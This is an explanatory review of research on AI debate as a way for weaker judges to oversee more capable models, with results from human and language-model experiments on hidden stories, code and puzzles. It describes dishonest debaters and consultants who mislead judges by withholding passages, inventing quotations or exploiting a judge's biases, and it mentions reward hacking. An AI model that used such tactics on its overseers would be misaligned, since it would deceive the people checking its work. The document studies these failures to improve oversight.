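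The true answer can't be close to both 0.3 and 0.8. Even if it lies in the middle, at 0.55, a perfect debater might answer 0.3 or 0.8 and be wrong by 0.25. In general, if swapping the order moves the judge's belief by δ, optimal play can produce an error of at least δ/2. If the debaters answer 0.3 and 0.8, whichever argues second gains a reward of 0.5, equal to the gap between their answers.

The test flags the example of the light with the unlikely switches, where the last speaker can push the judge's estimate above 95% or below 5%. It can also detect stalling. Suppose each debater has one disclosure and Bob has two rare objections. If Alice speaks second, she can answer the one he raises. If she speaks first, she can rule out only one in advance, so Bob raises the other and she cannot reply.

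A debate can pass the test and still leave the judge badly wrong. Whoever goes first, the judge ends at 1/4 in the valve example and at 1/2 in the example with evenly balanced switches. The judge who hears one point on each side ends at 18% instead of 95% in either order. All three debates therefore have a last-mover advantage of zero, so a small advantage is only weak evidence that a debate is accurate, even though a large one is evidence against it. The reasoning also assumes perfect debaters. With weaker ones, as in the digit experiment, part of the advantage may come from imperfect play.

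### Revealing one bit at a time

Sometimes a debater can reveal only part of a fact, such as the city where someone lives but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature in binary and having each disclosure reveal the next digit. For example, a feature with the value 0.75 is 0.11 in binary. The judge learns from the first digit that the value is at least 0.5, and from the second that it is between 0.75 and 1.

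Partial disclosures help if the features become less important at a known rate. Suppose that changing feature i by an amount d can change the true answer by at most L × d/2ⁱ, so each feature can matter half as much as the one before it. The number L sets the overall scale. Kovařík and Carey then bound the error of a debate with N disclosures each by

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down.

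For example, suppose the score is w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …, for which L = 1. The score depends on infinitely many features, so no finite number of disclosures determines it exactly. But with N = 100, the bound is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, less than 0.1% of a scale from 0 to 1.

The honest debater can guarantee this alone by revealing the most important digits first. They reveal a digit of feature 1, then one digit each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After 1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91 disclosures, the judge knows 13 digits of feature 1, 12 digits of feature 2, and so on down to one digit of feature 13. What remains unknown about each of these features can change the score by at most 1/2¹⁴. All the later features together can change it by at most 2/2¹⁴. The total is 15/16,384, or about 0.0009, which is within the bound. The opponent can't prevent this, because anything they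 reveal only narrows the possibilities further. (One inequality near the end of the published proof is wrong, so the proof as written doesn't establish the bound for every N. The calculation here doesn't use that inequality.)

The guarantee holds only if someone knows in advance which features matter most and how quickly their importance falls. That may be possible for the digits of a measurement. In a dispute about a drug or a policy, the debaters are likely to disagree about which considerations matter most, and a single unexpected fact may outweigh the rest.

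### Lies and broader claims

Debaters in feature debate never lie. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that the judge can check any one feature, so the threat of exposure deters lying, as in the cat-or-dog game. A 1995 model by Lipman and Seppi, which Glazer and Rubinstein describe, gives the assumption some support. Debaters in that model may lie, but they can also bring evidence against each other. A small amount of provable evidence is enough to sustain an equilibrium in which the judge believes a debater until the opponent refutes them.

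The more important omission is any claim about more than one feature. Alice can't say that all five valves work. If she could, Bob would have to name a broken one to dispute that, and the judge could check it, so one disclosure would replace five. The same change would settle the dispute about the light. If each debater had to state the position of every switch, a disagreement about the light would require them to disagree about at least one switch, and revealing that switch would show which debater was lying.

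Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this, and think broad claims are probably critical to debate's success. A broad claim commits the debater to its implications, which the opponent can then draw out, as Alice did with the blade of grass in the cat-or-dog game. The failures of feature debate therefore don't show that debates in ordinary language will fail, though similar problems could return in other forms, for example when even the broad claims need more explanation than the judge is willing to hear.

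A mathematical model that included such claims would also have to describe how they relate to each other and to the evidence. Kovařík and Carey propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each variable depends on others. Debaters could then make claims about any variable in the network, such as whether the picture contains an ear, and not only about individual pixels. Kovařík and Carey think this would be useful for theory but perhaps not for running real debates, because such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

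## Human debaters who may show only short quotations from a hidden story

Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model can reveal single facts but can't make broader claims about them. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University ran three experiments without that restriction. People argued in ordinary language about a short story and supported their claims with brief, exact quotations. In the first two experiments, reading the arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. In the third, judges were right more often after a debate than after questioning a single adviser.

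### The reading task

All three experiments took their questions from *QuALITY*, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. To find questions that people couldn't answer by skimming, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had writers read a whole text, about 5,000 words and punctuation marks on average, and write questions with four options each. Five people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and at least three others answered it with no time limit. About half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. On a sample of the hard questions, the majority answer of three careful readers was correct 89.1% of the time.

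As in the image games, the experimenters hide the material from the judge to simulate debaters who know more than the judge does. They know the right answer, so they can score the judge. Because the stories are fictional, general knowledge rarely helps the judge. In the 2023 experiment, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Exact quotations take the place of pixels, except that debaters can also choose where to cut a quotation off.

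### Two experiments in which the arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The arguments for the two answers were written independently, so neither responded to the other.

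The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story during that time. For some judgments they were given only the story, for some they also had the quotations for both answers, and for some they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story.

The experimenters had selected each wrong answer because hurried readers often chose it, because careful readers found it the most tempting, or for both reasons. The table gives the judges' accuracy for each group.

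| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The verified quotations raised the judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when the judges also saw the debaters' unverified arguments, which Parrish and colleagues interpret as no clear effect. Time pressure probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

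Each additional quotation also made the judges 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten additional words of argument added 1.2 points. Arguments for true answers were no longer than those for false ones, so the judges could not use length to identify the right answer. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said that they ignored the arguments or gave up on them as misleading. Workers who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

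Perhaps the judges needed to see each side answer the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to attack each of the earlier arguments, with new quotations if they wanted. After a trial with 32 judges, the experimenters kept the 16 best and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain. One payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and a stricter one raised this to 75%. These are the judgments after the counter-arguments:

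| Abstaining pays below | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because raters gave the arguments and counter-arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average. They also found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments responded directly to the argument they were meant to rebut.

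One example shows why a genuine quotation may not settle a dispute. In the story, an alien ship has captured some people and tells them that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The dispute was over whether the ship's main concern is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters or to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line. The dishonest writer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that they are absent from it.

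Parrish and colleagues also noticed that some questions required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story. Both answers to such a question can be partly right, so an opponent may have no false statement to expose.

### The 2023 experiment

The judges in 2022 could look at the story, so the limit on quotations hid nothing from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let judges see the story. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The experimenters used only hard questions that careful readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely reveal the answer.

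A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow.
3. The judge commented, asked questions and gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
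4. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters spoke in turn under the same caps.

A consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including up to 500 characters of quotations. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the quotations in one round of debate or consultancy could reveal at most 1.8% of it.

With no fixed number of rounds, the debaters could eventually have quoted the entire story. The judge's score discouraged this:

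log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. After more than 20 continuations, even a judge who is certain and correct scores less than −1 and would have done better to guess at the start. The penalty therefore acts as a second disclosure limit, on the total amount of quotation.

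| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story shown | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The project collected 413 sessions in all. In the other 163, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, and debate had no advantage.

With human debaters, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a lone adviser, even though they saw less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser has to quote a lot because the judge has little reason to believe the adviser's claims without proof. In a debate, as in the cat-or-dog game, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent doesn't refute it.

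The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The experimenters also added consultancy partway through the project, so the two formats had different mixes of participants. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar advantage, 10%, for human judges who heard AI advisers argue about disputed facts. Those judges already had opinions on the subject, unlike the ones who read about unfamiliar stories.

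How much an opponent helps depends on how often the adviser lies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones to reach 74% overall. On those figures, a consultant who lied in one case out of seven would leave the judge as accurate as a debate did:

6/7 × 88% + 1/7 × 60% = 84%.

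This is only a rough estimate, because judges who knew that lies were rare would probably be more trusting and easier to fool.

### Passages that stayed hidden and passages that judges misread

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, and a verdict could have more than one. The percentages correspond to about 25 consultancies and 24 debates.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
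|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 4% | 17% |

The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge never saw the decisive passage. The paper illustrates this with a debate and a consultancy about the same question. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the false answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

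In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After one round, the judge gave the false answer a 70% chance. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and another in which an official treats the invoice as evidence against the Cubans. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the correct answer.

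The consultant, who argued for the false answer, kept repeating the remark about disturbances. They showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice but not planting it. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant quoted half a sentence about the Cubans' arrest, then typed the other half without highlighting it because they had used up their quotation allowance. They left out the Cubans' complaint, a few words later in the story, that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the false answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something.

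The cap on quotations made this concealment easier. A consultant who can show only 500 characters at a time can blame the limit for leaving things out, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which lines to request. The participants learned that a dishonest consultant, when asked for evidence against their answer, could say that the story contained none. In a debate, the opponent can disprove this with a single quotation.

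Careful questioning can sometimes make up for the missing opponent. In another consultancy, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body altered for life on another planet. The consultant argued that the benefit was superhuman powers and quoted only part of a sentence about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge repeatedly asked for the surrounding words. The consultant then revealed that a law let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings, and the judge chose the correct answer, which was about labour and shorter sentences. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical.

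Letting an opponent quote withheld passages reduced the harm from withholding but didn't eliminate it. Withholding by a dishonest consultant contributed to a wrong verdict in about 13 of 96 consultancies (14%). The honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 11 of 154 debates (7%). The right to quote helps only if the honest debater notices that a passage matters and shows it in time. If both debaters were more skilled, the honest one should miss fewer of these passages, but the dishonest one would also be better at misleading the judge.

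Sometimes the judge saw the evidence and misread it. One question asked what the reader can understand about a story's opening scene, in which the narrator, Robert, has killed a man named Peter. The honest debater argued that Robert felt emotional about the killing and quoted the line where a tear runs down his cheek. The judge dismissed this argument for relying on early information, even though the question was about the opening. After a single round, the judge gave the false answer a 70% chance.

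Another round might have corrected that mistake, since the honest debater could have pointed out where the line came from. The scoring rule already favoured continuing, because a judge who is 90% sure can expect to gain more from becoming 92% sure than they lose to the penalty for another round. Judges still stopped too early, perhaps because another round took time and effort. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

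### Why the results differ

The 2022 and 2023 results are compatible because the experiments compared debate with different alternatives. In 2022, the alternative was a judge who saw the story and both sides' quotations but no arguments. In 2023, it was a judge who relied on a single consultant, who was dishonest half the time. No judge in the 2023 experiment saw only the debaters' quotations. In both years, the quotations may therefore have helped judges more than the arguments did, and the opposing debater may have helped in 2023 mainly by quoting passages that a dishonest consultant would have left out.

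Michael and colleagues offer other explanations. They think the 2022 judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. The judges in their own study could not skim the story. Michael and colleagues also point to their open-ended format, in which a debater always had to expect another reply, and to the judge's freedom to ask questions.

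Extra rounds alone probably don't explain the change. The 2023 debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between language models. But the language-model debates had a fixed length, so they don't test whether the threat of another round keeps debaters honest.

There is some evidence that the judge's questions helped. In early trials without them, honest debaters often ended the debate too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been, and judges stayed confused about basic points. The experimenters give no accuracy figures for those trials.

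The participants' skill may have mattered too. The 2023 judges were mostly trained debaters who received feedback after each session, and the two best were right in all 36 debates they judged. But the 2022 writers were also experienced, and neither project varied skill while keeping everything else the same.

None of the three experiments varied the quotation limit to measure its effect on accuracy. Michael and colleagues chose their caps of 750 and 250 characters after informal trials, in which debaters didn't always use all of a longer allowance and sometimes couldn't fit a coherent argument into a shorter one. Even with the final caps, the two debaters together left more than a quarter of their quotation allowance unused in an average round, so raising it slightly might have changed little. The 2022 experiments show that a few quotations are better than none when the judge can also skim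 the story, but not whether a judge who can't see the story would do better or worse with many more quotations.

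## Language-model debaters with word limits and checked quotations

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4 in 2023, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models had a clear advantage on the same kind of hidden-story questions. They also varied the limits on the debaters, which the experiments with human debaters had not done.

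### How the debates worked

The main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model the researchers had at the time. Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so each could answer only what the other had written in earlier rounds. The judge, who hadn't seen the story, then chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, so the two debaters could write 900 words over three rounds. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, for the same total. The debaters' target was 100 words, and a program discarded drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

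Debaters marked the words they were quoting, and a program labelled each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and unverified if it didn't. Quotations counted towards the 150-word limit but had no cap of their own, whereas Michael and colleagues had allowed only 250 characters of quotation per statement.

Unlike debaters in the pixel game, who can't show a false pixel, these debaters can invent quotations. The tool only labels an invented quotation as unverified, so it protects the judge only if the judge heeds the label. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Weaker debaters invented quotations more often, while stronger debaters used real quotations more often and quoted longer passages.

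To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had each one write 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't read the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. This selection didn't use the correct answers, so a developer could use the same method on questions that nobody can answer.

### How accurate the judges were

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
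|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Model judges given only the question and the two answers did no better than guessing. A model that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, and debate closed about 60% of the gap between these two accuracy levels.

The human results come from 21 people who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant both when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters during the debate (p = 0.048). Comparisons with the 60% baseline are rougher because it comes from a later batch of 24 different questions.

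People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the debate. This is some evidence against the 2023 experiment's suggestion that debate works partly because judges can ask questions. However, the 2023 debaters were people, who may have been better at answering questions than language models.

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultants in the image game also made a frozen judge less accurate. In both settings, an opponent gave the judge some protection against a skilled consultant.

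When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the usual reason was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages. Poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of these mistakes. The story often contained a line that would have proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater didn't use it, and sometimes it repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead. A larger allowance wouldn't help a debater who fills it with repeats. Another cause, present in 26% of the mistakes, was that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. (A mistake could have more than one cause.)

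### What happened when the limits changed

All of those debates had the same word limit and quotation tool, so their accuracy figures don't show what either contributed, but three smaller comparisons in the same paper do.

Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could lie more easily, and by far the most accurate with quotations alone. It was also less accurate in consultancy without the quotations.

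In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that people did slightly worse when they saw arguments along with both sides' quotations, but those people could also skim the story. The judge in this comparison could not skim the story, and unverified claims still helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The most useful limit in this task would therefore have been a ban on unverified claims. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a debate easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

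Debaters may still need to argue when the judge can't interpret the evidence alone. The experimenters chose questions that careful readers had all answered correctly, so the story usually contained passages that pointed to the answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mainly on the quotations. But a judge might not understand quotations from a medical trial without an explanation.

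In one tournament, two models each argued at about 100, 200 and 300 words per round, making six debaters. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, tended to favour longer arguments, even when they were worse. A word limit stops debaters from winning through length. Without one, a model trained to win would probably learn to write more. But the tournament measured only who won, so it doesn't show how often the judge was right. The bias might cancel out if both sides wrote 300 words.

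A trial with human judges suggests that the persuasive effect of longer arguments does cancel out when both debaters get more words, at least when people are judging. It compared debates with 80 to 110 words per argument to debates with 300 to 350. Accuracy after a finished debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the human experiments, including this one, so tripling the length probably made little difference. Nine of the 16 people surveyed said that longer arguments were easier to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a talkative AI persuades people more, but their participants heard only one side.

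To check whether debate's advantage came only from its longer transcripts, the experimenters also gave consultants twice a debater's word limit. Judges were still more accurate with debate.

**Number of rounds.** Each extra round lets the debaters show the judge more, which loosens the limit on the whole debate. Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

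None of the earlier experiments had shown a judge becoming less accurate as opposing debaters disclosed more. In the pixel game, judges were always more accurate with six pixels than with four. The drop in GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy is consistent with too much material overwhelming a weak judge, and it suggests that limits can be a protection as well as a handicap. The evidence is thin, because it concerns one old model and because each new round adds arguments, quotations and replies together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

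It also isn't clear why extra rounds didn't help the stronger judge. The researchers suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, but they also found that its arguments became less convincing each round, as measured by the scores used to select arguments. Those scores came from a model that was given a placeholder sentence instead of the opponent's newest argument, so they may miss that argument's effect.

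Consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to believe the consultant. A tight limit on rounds may therefore suit debate but harm consultancy, and comparisons between the two depend partly on the limit the experimenter chooses.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

When a story is hidden from the judge, even a weak debater has something useful to disclose. It is harder for debate to help a judge who can see everything but is less capable than the debaters. Khan and colleagues tested debate with such a judge before they settled on stories. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on general exam questions and did no better than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than a single model on nine of ten sets of questions.

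Part of the difficulty was that a model assigned a wrong answer to a maths problem often admitted the mistake or gave up, because its developers had trained it to be truthful. This would make a judge look accurate without testing whether it could detect lies. Debates about stories worked better because stories contain many sentences that seem to support a wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations more systematically. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy when the judge couldn't see the text. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, the advantage was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Verified quotations can't help much in those tasks, since quoting a problem that the judge has already read discloses nothing, so any help has to come from the reasoning.

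### How much of the argument the judge needs

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how much of that reasoning the judge uses. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, read the solution and said whether it was correct. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and also had to decide whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests and answer grids showed whether each solution was correct.

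The experimenters varied what else the judge saw:

- nothing beyond the solution;
- the proposer's defence of the solution, which makes this a consultancy;
- the critic's opening statement;
- a full debate, with the critic's opening and further speeches from both sides.

The table gives judge accuracy, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Proposer and critic, then judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
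|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

In the top three rows, the critic's opening raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The rest of the debate changed accuracy by less than one point, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without it on 94% to 99% of the questions. Limiting the critic to one statement would therefore have barely reduced these judges' accuracy, and stopping after the opening cost about a quarter to a half as much as a full debate.

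That one statement, however, gave the critic's reasons as well as its verdict, so the judge could check the reasoning. In one debate about a program, the critic argued that the code accepted inputs for which no solution exists, and the judge confirmed the error with a test case of its own. The experiment shows that the judge can do without the rebuttals, but it has no condition in which the critic says only "correct" or "incorrect". A bare verdict might work if the judge trusts a more capable critic, but then a dishonest critic could easily mislead the judge.

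The game was also less adversarial than most debates, because the critic was free to agree and both sides could win if the solution was correct and the critic recognized it. A proposer most needs the chance to reply when the critic is lying, and these critics had little reason to lie, although they objected to correct solutions by mistake in up to 10.7% of cases on the weakest pair. The results therefore don't show that rebuttals are useless when one side has to defend a falsehood.

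### When a critic makes no difference

The critic gave little or no help in the bottom two rows. Elasky and colleagues point out that in both pairs the critic was barely better, or slightly worse, than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The judges in those two pairs also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. These rates are estimates, because another language model classified the judge's reasoning and no person checked its labels. Even a short statement can do harm if the judge relies on it instead of checking.

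In one debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic's final speech named this case, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge could have found the error by following three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table that wrongly claimed the program treats zero as a special case, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. The judge already had the information it needed, so changing the disclosure limit would not have helped.

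The benefit also depends on the judge. On the larger Qwen pair, debate led consultancy by 14.0 points on the study's main score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The lead fell to 7.3 points when the experimenters removed some instructions from the judge's prompt, and to 3.3 points when they kept the instructions but replaced the judge with a model as capable as the critic. Both changes made the judge better at assessing solutions without a critic.

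### Seeing both sides or hearing them reply

In an earlier study using a hidden-story task, Arnesen and colleagues had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge read both. The judge's accuracy was about 77%, close to that of debate. Most of the benefit of an opponent in that task seems to come from the evidence it shows, and only a little from its rebuttals.

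Adding a second adviser doesn't by itself make the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues also tried two consultants on the programming tasks, each writing and defending its own solution. The judge did no better than with one consultant on the larger Qwen pair, and significantly worse on the smaller. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants had to defend different answers, so one of them always had a reason to show the evidence for the correct answer. Two consultants who pick their own answers can make the same mistake, and neither has any reason to look for faults in the other's work.

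Replies may matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. It weakened the judge by preventing step-by-step reasoning and keeping its written response under fifty words. It compared a single statement from one debater, a statement followed by the opponent's reply, and a statement followed by a reply and a counter-reply. With the weakened judge, each extra turn made the verdicts more reliable and the trained model more accurate. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the counter-reply gave no advantage over the single reply.

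Differences between the judges may explain why the weaker judge gained the most from extra turns here, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a less capable model that struggled to weigh a long exchange, whereas the weakened judge was a more capable model that needed the debaters' reasoning because it couldn't work out the problem for itself. Its debaters were also learning as they went, and a debater that expects a reply may make a better first statement. The best number of rounds probably depends on the judge.

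### Debates with a word limit and nothing to quote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate on real-world questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. They had no hidden text, so a quotation tool would have had nothing to check quotations against.

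The judges could start with mistaken beliefs, unlike judges who read about unfamiliar stories. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge a question about American policy towards them in the 1970s. The experimenters recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, and tried to have about half the judges begin with the correct general belief.

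The five human experiments involved 507 people, and each person judged one debate or consultancy. These were the results:

| What people judged | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

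Debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy did not, but guessing could explain more than half of the gain from debate. Each question had two answers, so a group that started at 41.3% would rise to about 50% if everyone guessed again. The consultancy group started higher, so guessing again would not have produced a similar gain. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

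Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When the experimenters did not give the judges a mistaken belief beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Both models answered most questions correctly before the debates, so a dishonest debater had more chances to change a correct answer than an honest one had to correct a mistake.

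The experimenters limited each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention, and they didn't vary the limit. So the results are evidence about debate with short arguments, but they don't show whether arguments should be short. The same is true of the main comparison in Khan and colleagues and of most of Kenton and colleagues' tests.

Adhikari and Lapata's debates about images also had no verified disclosures, and their judge was right on about 59% to 61% of the disputed questions. Model judges reached 76% with checked quotations, but the questions and rules were too different for a fair comparison. The experiment that removed the quotations and kept the stories, debaters and judge the same is better evidence that verification helps.

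Khan and colleagues think their results apply only to debates with verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a whole alternative story. They expect debates on other subjects to need their own forms of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Matching a quotation against one short story is much easier than deciding which of thousands of scientific papers a debater may quote.

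## A judge who may check only a few facts

Debaters who quote from a hidden story choose which passages the judge sees verified. A protocol could instead let the judge choose a few of the debaters' claims to have checked. Surprisingly, in a 2026 experiment by Joey Marcellino, a few checks made the judges less accurate than no checks.

### Three invented worlds and an oracle

For the forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, Marcellino had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, so that no judge could know anything about them in advance. Answering each of the 106 questions required several facts from a description and some judgement. One question was whether the Keth Blockade strengthened or weakened the Ossene Compact's economy relative to the Taran Confederacy's. The correct answer was that it strengthened the Compact, which learned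 to smelt iron while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that it weakened the Compact, which lost its tin supply and had to switch to an inferior technology at great cost.

Each debate went like this:

1. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong one, with three statements each.
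2. The judge read the finished debate but not the description. One judge was a third copy of the same model, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.
3. The judge could ask an "oracle" a set number of questions about factual claims in the debate. The oracle, another copy of the 70B model, had the description. Its instructions were to answer "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.
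4. The judge picked a winner.

Marcellino ran three debates per question, producing 318 transcripts, and tested each judge on all of them with zero, one, two and five checks. The 70B judge also tried 20 checks on 39 transcripts. The 8B judge couldn't, because that many questions and answers were more text than it could process. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
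|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. With two checks, the 70B judge got 30 of the 318 debates wrong, up from 6 with no checks, and the 8B judge got 83 wrong, up from 59.

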